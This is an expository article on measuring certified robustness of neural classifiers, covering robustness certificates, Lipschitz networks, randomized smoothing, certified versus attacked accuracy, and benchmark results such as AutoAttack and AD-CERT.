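# Measuring certified robustness of neural classifiers: certified accuracy, certified radii, margins and penalties for confident errors

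## What does a robustness certificate guarantee?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, a neural network that recognises road signs takes in the brightness values of a photograph and computes a number, called a class score, for each type of sign. It predicts the class with the highest score. Such networks can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on ones that someone has deliberately altered slightly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces this discovery to two groups that worked independently. Battista Biggio's group showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by perturbing its input, and Christian Szegedy's group found that deep image classifiers could fail even when the perturbation was too small to see. An adversarial example is an altered input that the classifier gets wrong although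 it gets the original right.

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier's prediction at a particular input stays the same for every perturbation up to a stated size. Testing with attacks can't prove this. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a failed attack shows only that this particular attack failed. Better attacks have broken many proposed defences.

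A certificate applies to one input, so comparing two classifiers means combining thousands of certificates into a score for each. The score can be, for instance, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given size, or the average size of its certificates. Different scores can rank the same classifiers differently, and all of them are subject to the limits of the individual certificates.

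### Perturbations and radii

The size of a perturbation depends on how it is measured, most often by the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. If an attacker raises 100 brightness values by 0.05 each, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 0.05 and an ℓ2 size of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 1.0 can change one pixel value in an image by the full 255 steps of its range, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

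The robust radius of an input is the distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Computing it for a deep network is very hard. In *MACER*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard for the ℓ1 norm and expect the same for ℓ2. A certified radius, which can be computed, is a proven lower bound on the robust radius. If the nearest differently labelled point is at distance 1.0, a certified radius of 0.64 is valid but leaves the stretch between 0.64 and 1.0 unproven, while a claimed radius of 1.1 would be false. Zhai and colleagues set both radii to zero wherever the prediction is wrong, which is a scoring convention, since a misclassified input also lies some distance from the decision boundary.

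A missing certificate is only weak evidence that an input is fragile. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes certificates as sound but not complete, meaning that every certified input is stable but the method may fail to certify some stable inputs. The paper also explains how the guarantee applies in practice, when the received image may already contain an attack. The user computes the certificate around the received image. If the clean original lies within the certified radius, the classifier gives it the same label, because distance is the same in both directions.

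### Verifying a fixed size

One way to obtain a certificate is to fix a size ε in advance and run a verifier, a program that either establishes that the prediction is constant within ε or returns "unknown". *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (Franco, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) formulates this as finding the smallest value of the predicted class's score minus a rival class's score, over all rival classes and all perturbed inputs within ε. If that value is positive, the predicted class outscores every rival throughout the region, and the certificate holds.

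A verifier that solves this problem exactly is complete, meaning that it produces a counterexample whenever the prediction is not stable. But complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. When Cohen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2019, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations.

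Most verifiers therefore solve an easier problem. They replace the set of outputs the network can reach with a larger set of simpler shape, and take the minimum over that. Enlarging the set cannot raise the minimum, so if the minimum over the larger set is 0.2, the true minimum is at least 0.2 and the input is certified. If it is −0.1, the true minimum could be −0.1 or 0.3, so the verifier returns "unknown". To find a certified radius, one runs the verifier at several values of ε and keeps the largest at which it certifies the input.

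### Lipschitz networks: radius from the margin

Some networks yield a radius directly, from a single evaluation. They are networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how fast the output scores can change per unit of change in the input: if two inputs lie a distance t apart, their score vectors lie at most L·t apart. The other ingredient is the margin m, the score of one class minus the highest score among the others. Taken for the predicted class, the margin is never negative. (Taken for the true class, it is negative whenever the prediction is wrong.) The certified ℓ2 radius is

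m / (√2 · L), with m taken for the predicted class.

A perturbation of ℓ2 size t moves the vector of scores by at most L·t. A move of that length shrinks the gap between the predicted class and a rival most when it lowers the predicted class's score and raises the rival's by equal amounts. By Pythagoras, each score then changes by at most L·t/√2, so the gap shrinks by at most √2·L·t. Since the gap starts at m or more, it stays positive as long as t is smaller than m/(√2·L).

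With a margin of 0.9 and L = 1, the radius is 0.9/1.414, or about 0.64. To flip the prediction, the two scores have to move by 0.45 each, a change of length √(0.45² + 0.45²), or about 0.64. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) derives the same bound for the other norms of this family. If inputs and scores are both measured in ℓ∞, the divisor becomes 2L, since both scores can then move by the full amount.

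A margin indicates robustness only relative to the Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying every score by ten raises the margin to 9 but also raises L to 10, so the radius stays at 0.64. The true L of an ordinary trained network is unknown. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound, but usually one that is far too large. If the bound is 10 and the true value is 1, the certified radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.064, even though the network is as stable as before. Designers of certifiable networks therefore constrain each layer during training so that the constant is known in advance, most often L = 1. Even then, the radius can be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. The two are equal only if the score gap shrinks at the maximum permitted rate all the way to the boundary.

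### Randomized smoothing: radius from a vote

When Cohen and colleagues wrote, relaxed verifiers and Lipschitz bounds were of little use for large general-purpose networks. Their method, randomized smoothing, needs no access to the network's internals. It runs an arbitrary base classifier on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the class that wins the majority vote. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the base classifier, which may remain as fragile as before.

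Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier returns the winning class on a noisy copy. The certified ℓ2 radius is

σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function: Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The radius is zero at p_A = 0.5 and grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

To see where the formula comes from, picture the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the input. Perturbing the input by a distance t shifts the cloud by t, and the prediction survives if the winning class still holds more than half of the shifted cloud. Nothing is known about the base classifier apart from p_A, so the proof has to assume the worst one compatible with it, the one that loses the most votes under this particular shift. By an argument akin to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, that worst case has a flat decision boundary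 at right angles to the shift. Only the noise along the direction of the shift then matters. At the start the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from the centre of the cloud, since that is the distance that leaves a share p_A on the near side. After the shift the distance is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − t, and the winning class holds a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ).

This exceeds one half exactly when t < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.64, since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. A perturbation of size 0.3 could cut the winning share from 90% to about 75% at worst, and one of size 0.64 could tie the vote. The Lipschitz example also gives 0.64, but only by coincidence, because its 0.9 is a difference between scores and the 0.9 here is a share of votes. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger ℓ2 ball knowing only p_A and σ.

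The formula requires p_A, which for a neural network can only be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first draw a small sample (100 noisy copies in their experiments) to guess the winning class. They then draw N fresh copies (the certification budget), count the votes for that class, and compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, which they use in the formula in place of p_A. With a small probability α, called the failure probability, this bound exceeds the true p_A and the resulting radius may be too large, so the certificate holds with probability 1 − α. Cohen and colleagues used N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, which allows up to ten false certificates on average on a test set of 10,000 images. Certificates from verifiers and Lipschitz bounds have no such failure probability.

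Sampling also reduces the certified radius. Suppose the winning class takes 90% of the votes, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. With 1,000 copies, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.87 and the radius is about 0.56; with 100,000 copies, the radius is about 0.63. Even if all N copies agree, the lower bound is only α^(1/N). At 100,000 copies, this limits the radius to roughly 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example, however stable the classifier is.

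If the lower bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains and returns neither a class nor a radius. This can happen because the vote is divided, or because the formula is simplified to treat all votes against the winner as if they went to a single rival. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) notes that this simplification forces an abstention whenever the winner has less than half the vote. For example, a class with 45% of the vote is a clear winner if its closest rival has 10%, and a longer version of the formula that uses the rival's share would give it a radius of about 0.29. An evaluation must still count such cases as abstentions. *Robust Privacy* (2026) points out, for a different application, that an evaluation that leaves out abstentions overstates what it has certified.

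Sampling requires many network evaluations per image, and some researchers have begun to give up part of the guarantee to avoid it. Without training a new network, Zargarbashi and colleagues calibrate a test that replaces 1,950 evaluations per image with one. They control the test's error only on average over many future inputs, of which at most 5% may pass the test even though an attack has flipped their prediction. This is weaker than a certificate in the usual sense because it doesn't guarantee the prediction for any particular input.

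### Stable predictions can be wrong

None of the three calculations uses the true label. The verifier compares rival classes with the predicted class, the Lipschitz radius uses the predicted class's margin, and smoothing counts votes for whichever class wins. A certificate therefore proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign with a certified radius of 0.64, it also classifies every image within 0.64 of the original as a speed limit sign. Brau and colleagues add that certifying correctness would require access to the true label when the network is used, which no current method comes close to providing.

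Each prediction on a labelled test set is either correct or wrong, and either certified or not at the chosen radius, which gives four groups. Two published experiments show how large these groups can be. Franco and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on ten classes of German traffic signs, reached 92.7% accuracy on 4,800 test images, and counted correct and incorrect certified images separately. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a smoothed ResNet-50 (a standard image network) on ImageNet photographs and reported both the share of images with a certificate and the share that are certified and correct. The other entries below follow by subtraction.

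| Outcome | What it means | Traffic signs, ℓ∞, ε ≈ 0.003 | ImageNet, ℓ2, radius 0.5, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, certified | Right, and no perturbation within the radius can change it | about 75% | 47.6% |
| Correct, not certified | Right on the clean image; stability unproven | about 18% | 12.4% |
| Wrong, certified | Wrong, and wrong throughout the radius | about 1% | 7.0% |
| Wrong, not certified | Wrong on the clean image; stability unproven | about 6% | 33.0%, of which 21.2 points are abstentions |

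The columns use different data and different norms, so they cannot be used to rank the two classifiers. They show that the wrong-and-certified group can range from marginal to substantial. On ImageNet, about one certified image in eight is misclassified. Certified accuracy, the score researchers report most often, is the first row alone, and it does not distinguish among the other three groups. A user who does not know the true label cannot tell a certified error from a certified correct prediction. Merkli, Bielik and colleagues write in *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy* that robustly trained models are often stable and wrong on many samples, which gives a false sense of safety.

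Wrong predictions tend to lose their certificates at smaller radii than correct ones, at least on images like those in the training data. Franco and colleagues found that a modest stability requirement removed roughly 75% of the misclassified images and only 11% of the correctly classified ones. But they also prove that a ReLU network's predictions become certifiable for inputs sufficiently far from the training data, so an image that belongs to none of the classes can receive a label and a valid certificate.

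## What does certified accuracy at a fixed radius tell us?

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. If it labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and 500 of those have a certified radius of 0.5 or more, its clean accuracy is 80% and its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 50%. Errors and abstentions count as failures at every radius.

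Certified accuracy at radius r is a lower bound on what Brau and colleagues call robust accuracy, the share of inputs that are classified correctly and truly stable up to r. Robust accuracy usually can't be computed. Certified accuracy can be lower because an input's certified radius can be smaller than its robust radius. With randomized smoothing, the bound holds only up to the failure probability α, so Cohen and colleagues call their figure "approximate" certified accuracy. They also give a correction for possible false certificates, but leave it out of their main results because its effect is negligible when α is small.

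### One inequality for Lipschitz networks

For a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, a single comparison settles both conditions. Brau and colleagues write certified ℓ2 accuracy at radius r as the probability that

true-class margin > √2 · L · r.

For a correct prediction, this inequality is the certified radius formula rearranged. For a wrong one, the true-class margin is negative, so the inequality fails at every r. With L = 1 and r = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71, so a correctly classified image with a margin of 0.9 counts toward certified accuracy, but one with a margin of 0.6 doesn't.

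Designers also use this inequality to train networks. A common training penalty, the hinge loss, equals the amount by which the margin falls short of √2·L·r. It is zero once the margin reaches that threshold, so increasing the margin further doesn't reduce the loss. A more recent loss puts less weight on images that are well past the target, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the other images. Designers can also adjust a setting called the temperature to raise certified accuracy at large radii, but this lowers clean accuracy. The radius a designer targets therefore affects the network itself as well as its score.

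### The curve, and two classifiers on ten test points

Plotting certified accuracy against r gives a curve that starts at clean accuracy (less any abstentions) and can only fall. Take two classifiers, A and B, and ten test points. Their certified radii are:

| | Correct predictions (8) | Wrong predictions (2) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.8, 1.8 |

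Counting the correct predictions whose radius is at least r gives their certified accuracies:

| Radius r | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The comparison depends on which radius is reported. A and B tie at r = 0.25 and r = 0.5, but A leads by 20 points at r = 0.4 and B leads by 40 points at r = 1.0. All of these scores are correct, but none shows that one classifier is better than the other in general.

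At r = 0.5, A's certificate of exactly 0.5 counts as much as B's certificates of 1.5, because exceeding the threshold earns no extra credit. A's two predictions at 0.4 earn no credit, the same as its two errors. This cutoff makes the score sensitive to small changes in r when many radii are close together. For example, B's score drops from 80% at r = 0.30 to 40% at r = 0.31.

Certified accuracy doesn't depend on the radii of wrong predictions. B's errors have larger certified radii than any of its correct predictions, and at r = 1.6 they are the only predictions it still certifies. If they had radii of 0.1, like A's errors, every number in the second table would stay the same. Conditional certified accuracy, covered later, would change.

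### Choosing the radius

Certified accuracy is especially useful because it measures robustness to a stated threat. If an attacker can change an input by at most 0.5, certified accuracy at 0.5 is the share of test inputs guaranteed to be classified correctly whatever the attacker does within that limit. An average of radii, discussed in later sections, does not give this share for any particular attacker.

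Certified accuracy at radius r is useful only if r describes a real attacker. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) derives r from one. Its classifier is a language model that reads the features of network traffic as text and flags attacks. Li lets a remote attacker change each feature they can set directly, such as ports and packet sizes, by up to 0.05 on a normalised scale. One dataset has 14 such features, so the largest possible change has an ℓ2 length of 0.05·√14, or about 0.19, and a certificate of that radius covers every such attack. Certified accuracy at the matching radius is between 55% and 100% on two datasets. On a third, the standard training recipe fails, and more training on noisy copies is needed to reach 69% to 76%.

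We can infer little from these scores about robustness to a stronger attacker. Li's threat model also includes changes of 0.15 per feature, which would require a radius of 0.56. With 200 noisy copies per input and σ = 0.25, smoothing can't certify a radius above about 0.46, so certified accuracy against that attacker would be zero however good the classifier is.

Image classification has no such analysis behind most of its radii. Researchers mostly use the following ones, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes:

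| Data and norm | Customary radii | Mainly used for |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 2/255 and 8/255 | verifiers and networks trained for them |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 (0.14 to 0.42) | Lipschitz networks |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | multiples of 0.25 | randomized smoothing |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 0.5, 1, 2, 3 | randomized smoothing |

Researchers usually rescale the 255 steps of brightness to run from 0 to 1, so 2/255 means two steps. The four ImageNet radii come from Cohen and colleagues, who reported them in 2019. Researchers seem to have chosen these numbers based more on what methods could certify at the time, and on comparability with older results, than on any particular attacker.

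Radii in different norms are not interchangeable. On CIFAR-10, a certificate at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 does not imply one at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or vice versa, because each radius allows perturbations that the other excludes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, and changing all of them by 2/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 0.43, about three times 36/255. An ℓ2 perturbation of 36/255 can change a single value by 36/255, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 2/255.

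### Why no single noise level serves all radii

In randomized smoothing, certified accuracy curves routinely cross because of differences in the noise level σ. The certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), so certifying a prediction at radius r requires the winning class to receive at least a Φ(r/σ) share of the votes. At r = 0.5, this is 97.7% for σ = 0.25, 84% for σ = 0.5 and 69% for σ = 1.0. More noise lowers the required share, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, so the winning share falls and more predictions are wrong or end in abstention. At small radii, this harm outweighs the benefit. At large radii, a low σ is useless because the required share is too close to 100%. For r = 1.5 and σ = 0.25, it is Φ(6), which is about one in a billion below 1 and too high to establish with any practical number of noisy copies.

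On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues obtained their best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25 and at radius 3 with σ = 1.0. The first classifier had a clean accuracy of 67%, and the second had 44%.

One remedy is to choose σ separately for each image. But the smoothing proof assumes that a perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies without changing its width. If σ depends on the input, an attacker who perturbs the image might also change σ, and the certificate would no longer hold. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the certificate still holds as long as σ is constant within the certified ball around the input, even if it varies outside the ball.

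Their method enforces this with two smoothed classifiers. The first selects a noise level σ for the image from a short list, for example 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Because this classifier is smoothed, it has a radius within which its choice can't change. The second classifies the image at the chosen noise level and gives a radius for the label. The final certificate is the smaller of the two radii. If the choice of σ is certified up to 0.9 and the label up to 1.4, the certificate is 0.9. Each stage uses half of the permitted failure probability, so the total is still α.

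To train the first classifier, Sun and colleagues estimate each training image's certified radius at every noise level, using only 100 noisy copies. The training targets reflect how much the choice of noise level matters for each image. If an image has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three levels, choosing the wrong level reduces its radius from 1.6 to 0, whereas with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 the reduction is only from 0.4 to 0.3. Certification takes 22.6 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

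The table gives their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm, with 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001. Multiscale is an earlier method that keeps the largest noise level at which it can certify the image. The classifiers with a fixed σ use pretrained components without further training, while the other two methods include some fine-tuning.

| Method | r = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
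|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| Dual smoothing | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% |

Dual smoothing has higher certified accuracy than fixed σ = 1.0 at every radius shown, and leads by more than 20 points on clean images. It also leads Multiscale by about six points at radii 0.5 and 0.75, which the paper's abstract reports as relative improvements of 15.6% and 20.0%. But up to radius 1.25 it stays a few points below fixed σ = 0.5, whose accuracy then drops to zero because no certificate at that noise level can exceed about 1.6. The pattern is similar on ImageNet up to radius 1.5. At 2.0, dual smoothing certifies 17.0% of the images, compared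 with 24.0% for fixed σ = 1.0 and 25.2% for Multiscale.

The method therefore offers a good compromise over a range of radii. A user who knows the attacker's limit can still do better by tuning one noise level to that limit.

### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

The same experiments indicate how much smoothing has improved on ImageNet. In the ℓ2 norm, the highest certified accuracies that Sun and colleagues report are 64.4% at radius 0.5, 52.4% at 1.0 and 25.2% at 2.0, compared with 49%, 37% and 19% for Cohen and colleagues in 2019. The first two of the newer figures use a fixed σ of 0.5 and denoised smoothing, in which a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise from images) cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. These may not be the best results for smoothing. On CIFAR-10, for instance, Sun and colleagues also use a separately trained model that they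 describe as the state of the art at large radii.

Lipschitz networks long did poorly on ImageNet. Most had 32 million parameters or fewer, and making them larger soon stopped helping. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters and find that accuracy keeps rising with size. They claim better clean and certified ℓ2 accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 and two other small-image datasets, and an improvement of up to 8% on ImageNet at radius 1. The comparison does not include smoothing.

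Changes to the layers reduced computation enough to make the larger size practical. Lipschitz networks rely on orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length and so keep the bound for the whole network tight. Earlier methods rebuilt these matrices from unconstrained parameters during training, which took considerable computation. Hu and colleagues update the matrices directly in steps that keep them orthogonal, and use an approximation for each step that takes little computation. They also replace convolutions, the usual means of combining neighbouring pixels, with simple shifts of the image's features. They prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image's edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed.

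Brau and colleagues caution that part of the recent progress in records of this kind comes from extra training data. They cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, and another study in which artificially generated images added as much as 8%.

A certified score can also be wrong if the program that computes it is flawed. Researchers who formally checked the code for an earlier Lipschitz method found flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than would be possible if that score were correct. Brau and colleagues note that LipNeXt trains in reduced numerical precision, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

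### Is there a ceiling?

A certified accuracy of 60% looks poor if 100% is possible, but good if the maximum is 67%. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) argue that the maximum is well below 100% because of Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve on a task. Bayes error is above zero when classes overlap, as when the same blurry photograph could show a cat or the back of a dog.

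Requiring robustness makes this worse. Suppose each input is a single number and two classes are equally common, with the first spread evenly from 0 to 6 and the second from 4 to 10. A third of all inputs lie between 4 and 6, where the two classes are equally likely, so the best possible accuracy is 83%. If we require a certified radius of 1, a classifier with its threshold at 5 can't certify anything between 4 and 6. Its certified accuracy is therefore 67%, and no other threshold does better.

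Certified accuracy can be lost even when the classes don't overlap. If the classes run from 0 to 5 and from 5 to 10, perfect clean accuracy is possible, but a fifth of the inputs lie within 1 of the threshold. Only a gap between the classes prevents this loss, as when they run from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10 and a threshold at 5 certifies every input at radius 1.

Zhang and Sun treat the general case by spreading each example's label over its neighbourhood, which blurs the distribution of each class. They prove that this blurring never lowers the Bayes error. Their estimate of the unavoidable robust error combines the share of inputs too close to the boundary between the blurred classes with the Bayes error on the rest. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the estimate implies a ceiling of 67.49% on certified accuracy. The best published certified accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84%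 in 2023, which would mean that most of the attainable improvement had already happened.

The main assumption is that the classes overlap or nearly touch. Critics reply that the classes in real image sets are well separated. Zhang and Sun answer that photography and compression lose information, and that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 images disagreed on more than a third of them. This disagreement shows that some images are ambiguous, but not how much of the data lies within 2/255 of another class.

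The calculation depends on the estimated shape of each class, and this estimate is its weakest part. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a small cloud of probability around each known example and adds the clouds up. This method is rough in 3,072 dimensions, and the clouds can make classes appear to overlap where their images don't.

The formula itself can also give too low a ceiling, because it averages over the blurred distribution while test images come from the original one. In the example with a gap between the classes, it gives an unavoidable error of about 6%, even though a threshold at 5 certifies every input. The 67.49% figure is therefore better read as an estimate than a proven limit.

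Attack results are also evidence against the ceiling that Zhang and Sun calculated for a radius of 2/255. Brau and colleagues cite a network that keeps 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest standard attacks, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, four times that radius. If the ceiling is right, at least 6% of the test images must have adversarial examples within 2/255 that those attacks missed even when allowed 8/255.

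## How does certified accuracy compare with accuracy under attack?

Empirical robust accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after a given set of attacks, each limited to perturbations of size r. If a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly and the attacks flip 140 of those predictions, its clean accuracy is 80% and its empirical robust accuracy is 66%. Empirical robust accuracy depends on the attacks as well as the classifier, so it means little unless we know which attacks the evaluator ran.

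### How an attack searches

The most popular attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's scores turn against the true class. The gradient of the loss shows, for each brightness value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Under an ℓ∞ limit, one round of PGD is

x_new = P(x + η · sign(gradient)).

At each step, the attack moves every brightness value by a fixed amount η in the direction that increases the loss. The projection P then returns any value that has moved more than r from the original, or left the valid range, to the nearest allowed value. Suppose r is 8 brightness levels, η is 2, and the gradient for a value that starts at 100 is always positive. The value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step takes it to 110, and P returns it to 108. The attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels the resulting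 image.

If PGD fails, we know only that this search, with its particular starting point, step size and loss, did not find an adversarial example. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identify the fixed step size as a common cause of misleading failures. It strongly affects the result, and evaluators often choose it badly. Running more iterations rarely helps, because the loss levels off after the first few.

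The other cause is the usual loss, cross-entropy. Its gradient shrinks towards zero as the classifier's probability for the true class approaches 1, and the computer eventually rounds it to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any predictions. On one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.3%, a cross-entropy attack left 79.7% of the images correctly classified. A similar search with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores left 41.2%.

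### AutoAttack

To make evaluations less dependent on such choices, Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. Both start with a step of twice the radius and check progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step and resume from the best point so far.

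One version uses cross-entropy, and the other targets nine wrong classes in turn. In its basic form, the second version's loss is the negative of the true-class margin divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. If the true class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the ratio before the sign is reversed is 2/4, or 0.5. Scores of 50, 30 and 10 give the same ratio, so rescaling the scores can no longer hide weaknesses from the attack.

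The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, evaluating the network up to 5,000 times. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

Using several attacks matters because a defence can stop one completely and still be weak against others. On a CIFAR-10 defence with 79.3% clean accuracy, FAB caused no additional errors, but the two versions of PGD reduced accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. Only 18.5% of images withstood all four attacks, compared with the 52.4% reported by the defence's designers. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components and measured lower accuracy under attack than published for 48 of them. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight,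 including one defence with a published accuracy of 64.25% and a measured accuracy of zero.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example. An adaptive attack, designed around the weaknesses of one defence, may succeed where AutoAttack fails. *RobustBench*, a leaderboard from 2020 that evaluates networks with AutoAttack, therefore restricts the kinds of model it accepts and invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks.

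### Four accuracies in a fixed order

For one classifier, one norm, one radius and one test set,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

As the previous section explained, certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that are classified correctly and whose predictions are stable up to r. True robust accuracy is at most accuracy under attack, because no attack within r can change a stable prediction. Accuracy under attack is at most clean accuracy, because inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack count as failures in all four scores.

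The order is also a useful check on the software. If attacks within the radius push accuracy below the certified figure, at least one of the two programs has a bug. The flawed certification code in the previous section fails this check on handwritten digits. (Randomized smoothing needs some allowance for its failure probability α.)

Suppose the classifier with 66% accuracy under attack also has a certified accuracy of 62%. Its 1,000 test images then fall into four groups:

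| Images | Status at radius r |
|---|---|
| 200 | wrong without any attack |
| 140 | correct, but an attack succeeds |
| 40 | correct; no attack succeeds and no proof exists |
| 620 | correct and certified |

The 40 undecided images are 4% of the test set, so true robust accuracy is between 62% and 66%. It is 66% if all 40 are stable and the certificates were too loose to show it, and 62% if all 40 have adversarial examples that the attacks were too weak to find.

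Given enough time, a complete verifier would return either a proof or a counterexample for each image. If it proved 30 stable and found counterexamples for ten, true robust accuracy would be 65%, so the certified score was three points too low and the attack score one point too high. A stronger attack might find the ten counterexamples, but it could never show that the other 30 images have none.

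In Croce and Hein's results, a stronger attack closed most of the gap between accuracy under attack and verified accuracy for one network. The network, which classifies handwritten digits and was trained for verification, had a published accuracy under attack of 96.38% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 and a verified accuracy of 93.32%. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy under attack to 93.96%. At least 2.4 of the original 3.1 points were therefore due to a weak attack, and only 0.64 points remain undecided.

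A small gap means we know a classifier's robustness precisely, but the classifier may still not be robust. A program that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has a gap of zero, with all four accuracies at 10%.

### Networks trained for certification

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack depends heavily on how a network was trained. The usual defense against attacks is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples that PGD generates as training proceeds. This tends to produce networks that are hard to fool but also hard to verify. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and ease of verification are independent. A linear classifier, for instance, is trivial to certify because an input's distance to the decision boundary has a simple formula, but the classifier is still fragile if that distance is small.

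Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, try to obtain both properties with AD-CERT. They use an adversarially trained "teacher" to train a "student" of the same design, a seven-layer convolutional network, on a weighted sum of two losses. The first is low when the student gives an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image. The second comes from interval bound propagation, which passes the lowest and highest possible brightness of each pixel through the network layer by layer. This produces a box containing every set of class scores the attacker could cause, and the loss is high if a wrong class has the highest score anywhere in the box.

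On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rise as Melis and colleagues reduce the weight on the box. Certified accuracy also rises at first, but then falls sharply because the verifier can no longer handle the network.

Their evaluation runs AutoAttack on each correctly classified image and then, if the attack fails, a series of increasingly strong verifiers. The last is a complete one, but the total time limit is 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for the students, all in the ℓ∞ norm:

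| Data and radius | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 points |

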